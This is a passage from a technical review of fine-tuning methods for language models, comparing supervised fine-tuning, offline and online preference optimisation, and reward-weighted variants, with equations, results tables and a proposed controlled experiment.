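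Two measurements support the explanation. A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a policy used as a reward model, even though both started from the same network and used the same data. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was also about as good as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at picking the best of the summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which suggests that judging summaries does not need a large network.

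The team also tried to remove the advantage. First they cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one would be hardly more complex than judging one. Then they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L. A model has to know the hidden reference summary to judge by that score, and a model that knew it could simply write it.

| Task | Offline DPO | After a round of online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
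| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Full summaries, ROUGE-L score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage shrank or vanished, as predicted, but other explanations also fit these results. A two-word summary leaves almost no room for exposure bias, so the first test cannot distinguish that explanation from the new one. In the second test, a reward model without access to the reference will give unreliable scores, and training on them should not help, whatever causes the usual gap.

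The results from Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset also fit this account poorly. The dataset contained all of the preference model's labels, so the offline learner had the simpler model's judgments, yet it usually improved little. A good preference model and fresh responses may both be necessary. Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh responses help by teaching a language model to recover from mistakes, since it cannot delete a token it has written. However, it can often correct itself in the next sentence, and the agents described earlier repaired many of their errors.

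### Adding a reward to demonstrations

A developer who has demonstrations but no comparisons can still move SFT closer to reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues write the SFT gradient as a policy gradient in which the demonstration gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y)$ and every other response gets zero. A demonstration with a probability of 0.01 under the model gets a reward of 100. SFT therefore pushes hardest towards the demonstrations with the lowest probability, whether they contain a contractor's mistake or knowledge the model lacks.

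Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, weakened that push. Their method, GOLD, treats the demonstrations as recorded behaviour from which to learn a better policy, and works as follows:

1. Train the model with ordinary maximum likelihood.
2. Weight each token of a demonstration by the probability that the current model gives it. A floor keeps the weight from reaching zero, and the copy of the model that supplies the weights changes only occasionally.
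3. Multiply this weight by an estimate of how well the text continues, using the first model's probabilities for the next few tokens as the reward.

Apart from that reward, GOLD changes the objective in a simple way. Multiplying the gradient of $\log\pi$ by $\pi$ gives the gradient of $\pi$, so the method maximises the average probability of the demonstrations instead of their average log-probability. Take the earlier case in which nine of ten demonstrators write a sound response and one invents a fact. If $q$ is again the model's probability of inventing the fact, and each response counts as a single choice, the new objective is

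$$0.9\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q$$

This is highest at $q = 0$, whereas maximum likelihood gives $q = 0.1$. The model drops the minority's mistake although nobody has identified it. But like greedy decoding, it would always make a mistake that most of the demonstrators shared.

Pang and He found that GOLD outperformed maximum likelihood and online policy gradients on summarisation, question generation and translation, in both automatic and human evaluations. GOLD still trains on human-written prefixes, but it narrows the range of text the model generates, which may keep the model's output closer to those prefixes after training.

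*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) applied nearly the same weighting to large language models under the name dynamic fine-tuning, and reported gains in mathematics. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found the method unstable on some other tasks. A likely drawback is that facts the model does not know get almost no weight, because they start with a tiny probability.

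### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

When somebody has filtered the demonstrations, the reward is 1 for each response that passed and 0 for each that failed. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show how SFT on such data relates to the reward. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the source of the responses before filtering. The expected reward of the policy is an average over that source, with each response weighted by how much more often the policy writes it:

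$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,r(y)\right]$$

Since $z \ge 1 + \log z$ for any positive $z$, replacing the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the filtered data, up to scale. SFT thus raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward. The two sides are equal when the policy matches the source, and they separate as training moves it away. If the source writes "Canberra" 35% of the time, the bound behaves like this:

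| Policy's probability of "Canberra" | Expected reward | Minimum guaranteed by SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The looseness of the bound does no harm here, because both columns rise together, but it matters when the model cannot fit all the good responses. In the earlier example with "New York" and "Los Angeles", the limited model that mixes the words evenly has an expected reward of 0.5 and a lower bound of about 0.31. The limited model that always writes "New York" has an expected reward of 1 but a lower bound of minus infinity, so maximising the bound selects the worse model.

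Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT tightens the bound by giving each filtered response a weight of $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a distribution that gradually follows the policy. In the example, a $q$ that favours "New York" would give that response more weight and allow the model to drop the other. If $q$ follows the policy too closely, a few responses get enormous weights and training becomes noisy, so the method limits how extreme the weights can be. It reached 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and beat ordinary SFT on the same data.

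Other groups found smaller benefits from importance-weighted SFT. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports that it averaged 31.86 across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.28 for ordinary SFT, and that it did worse than ordinary SFT on some benchmarks with Llama models. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also ranks importance-weighted SFT below its own method. Both papers propose competing methods, so their results need the same caution as the original claims.

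Reweighting the examples in a dataset cannot add responses that the dataset lacks. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* adds that training on positive examples alone keeps the policy close to the source of the data, so a developer can make only limited progress before sampling new responses.

Learning a reward from plain demonstrations can also get more out of them, as Swamy and colleagues' explanation would suggest. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT implicitly learns a reward for each token. They extracted this reward from a finished SFT model, used it for reinforcement learning, and improved instruction following with no further human data. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports benefits even without new samples from the model, especially in keeping its outputs varied.

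### A better teacher instead of feedback

Better demonstrations might make reinforcement learning unnecessary, as the LIMA experiment suggested. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, for pipelines in which one AI model writes the demonstrations and another judges the responses. Many developers at the time used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 to judge the responses, so the trained model didn't benefit from GPT-4's abilities until the feedback stage.

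SFT on all the training prompts was hardly better than SFT on a tenth of them, so the team's feedback pipeline used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for AI feedback. This pipeline clearly improved on SFT alone when the demonstrations came from the public datasets of the day. But when the stronger model wrote the demonstrations, SFT alone matched or beat the whole pipeline, and adding AI feedback to these better demonstrations brought little gain.

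The finding undermines many reported benefits of AI feedback, because the comparison gave the AI feedback side a better source of information. It applies less to human feedback, because people can often recognise a good response that they could not have written, whereas GPT-4 could write the responses it would have judged good.

### Memorising and generalising

Most of the evidence so far concerns prompts like those used in training. The best-known claim about unfamiliar prompts comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision-language model on two tasks, then tested it with changed rules. One task was a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was a navigation task, in which the instructions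 switched from compass directions to "left" and "right".

| Text version of the task, new rules | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Under the new rules, SFT destroyed an ability that the model already had, while reinforcement learning improved it. Chu and colleagues still did not recommend skipping SFT. They started their reinforcement learning runs from an SFT model because the base model did not follow instructions well enough to earn rewards.

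Lin, Sang and colleagues disputed the general conclusion later that year in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They studied the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes into place. They attributed SFT's poor generalization to training prompts that always stated the same rule. A model can then reach a low loss without reading the rule, much as the models in the star-graph task found a shortcut. When they varied the instructions in the training data, SFT models adapted to rules they had not seen. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations also helped with harder versions of the puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or surpassed their reinforcement learning baselines.

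This does not fully explain Chu and colleagues' result, since reinforcement learning worked even with the fixed instructions. One likely reason is that a model forgets less when it trains on its own text. The title's claim is still too broad, because although training on narrow demonstrations can make a model worse outside their range, a developer can often prevent this by changing the data.

### Which tasks favour which method

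Offline and supervised methods do best when the data already contain what the model needs. This happens when a stronger model can write the demonstrations, when the instructions cover the variations users will ask for, or when responses are so short that judging one is no easier than writing one. As Zhao and colleagues point out, these methods can also teach a behaviour that the model would almost never produce by itself. Reinforcement learning works poorly in that case because it can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces.

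The evidence that online training outperforms offline training is strongest when responses are at least a few sentences long, the number of comparisons is limited, and the judge generalises well. Summarisation meets these conditions, and Tang and colleagues also found an advantage for helpfulness. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap for agents, whose tasks require longer planning, but did not test this.

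Work from 2026 gives little support for calling either method better overall. Zhu and colleagues still describe a trade-off in which SFT is efficient but prone to memorising, while reinforcement learning generalises better but is more resource-intensive. Kutasov and colleagues found that the two had similar effects when they used the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues review methods that combine them, including ReLIFT, which uses reinforcement learning on most questions and switches to SFT on the hardest, where the model rarely finds a correct answer to learn from.

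No published comparison has given both sides equal human effort on a general assistant. A decisive experiment would start from one strong SFT model and spend the same number of labelling hours in two ways, on new demonstrations and on comparisons. The comparisons would then go to three versions of training with the same loss:

- offline training on the original responses;
- offline training on a large fixed set of the starting model's responses, labelled by a reward model;
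- online training on fresh responses, labelled by the same reward model.

The second version would show how much of the gain comes from the judge alone, and the third how much fresh responses add. New human judges would have to rate the results, with computation matched across versions and each version at its best KL divergence, so that over-optimising a proxy did not count as success. Repeating the experiment with short and long responses would test the role of accumulating errors. Increasing the number of comparisons by factors of ten would test Swamy and colleagues' prediction that offline training eventually catches up.
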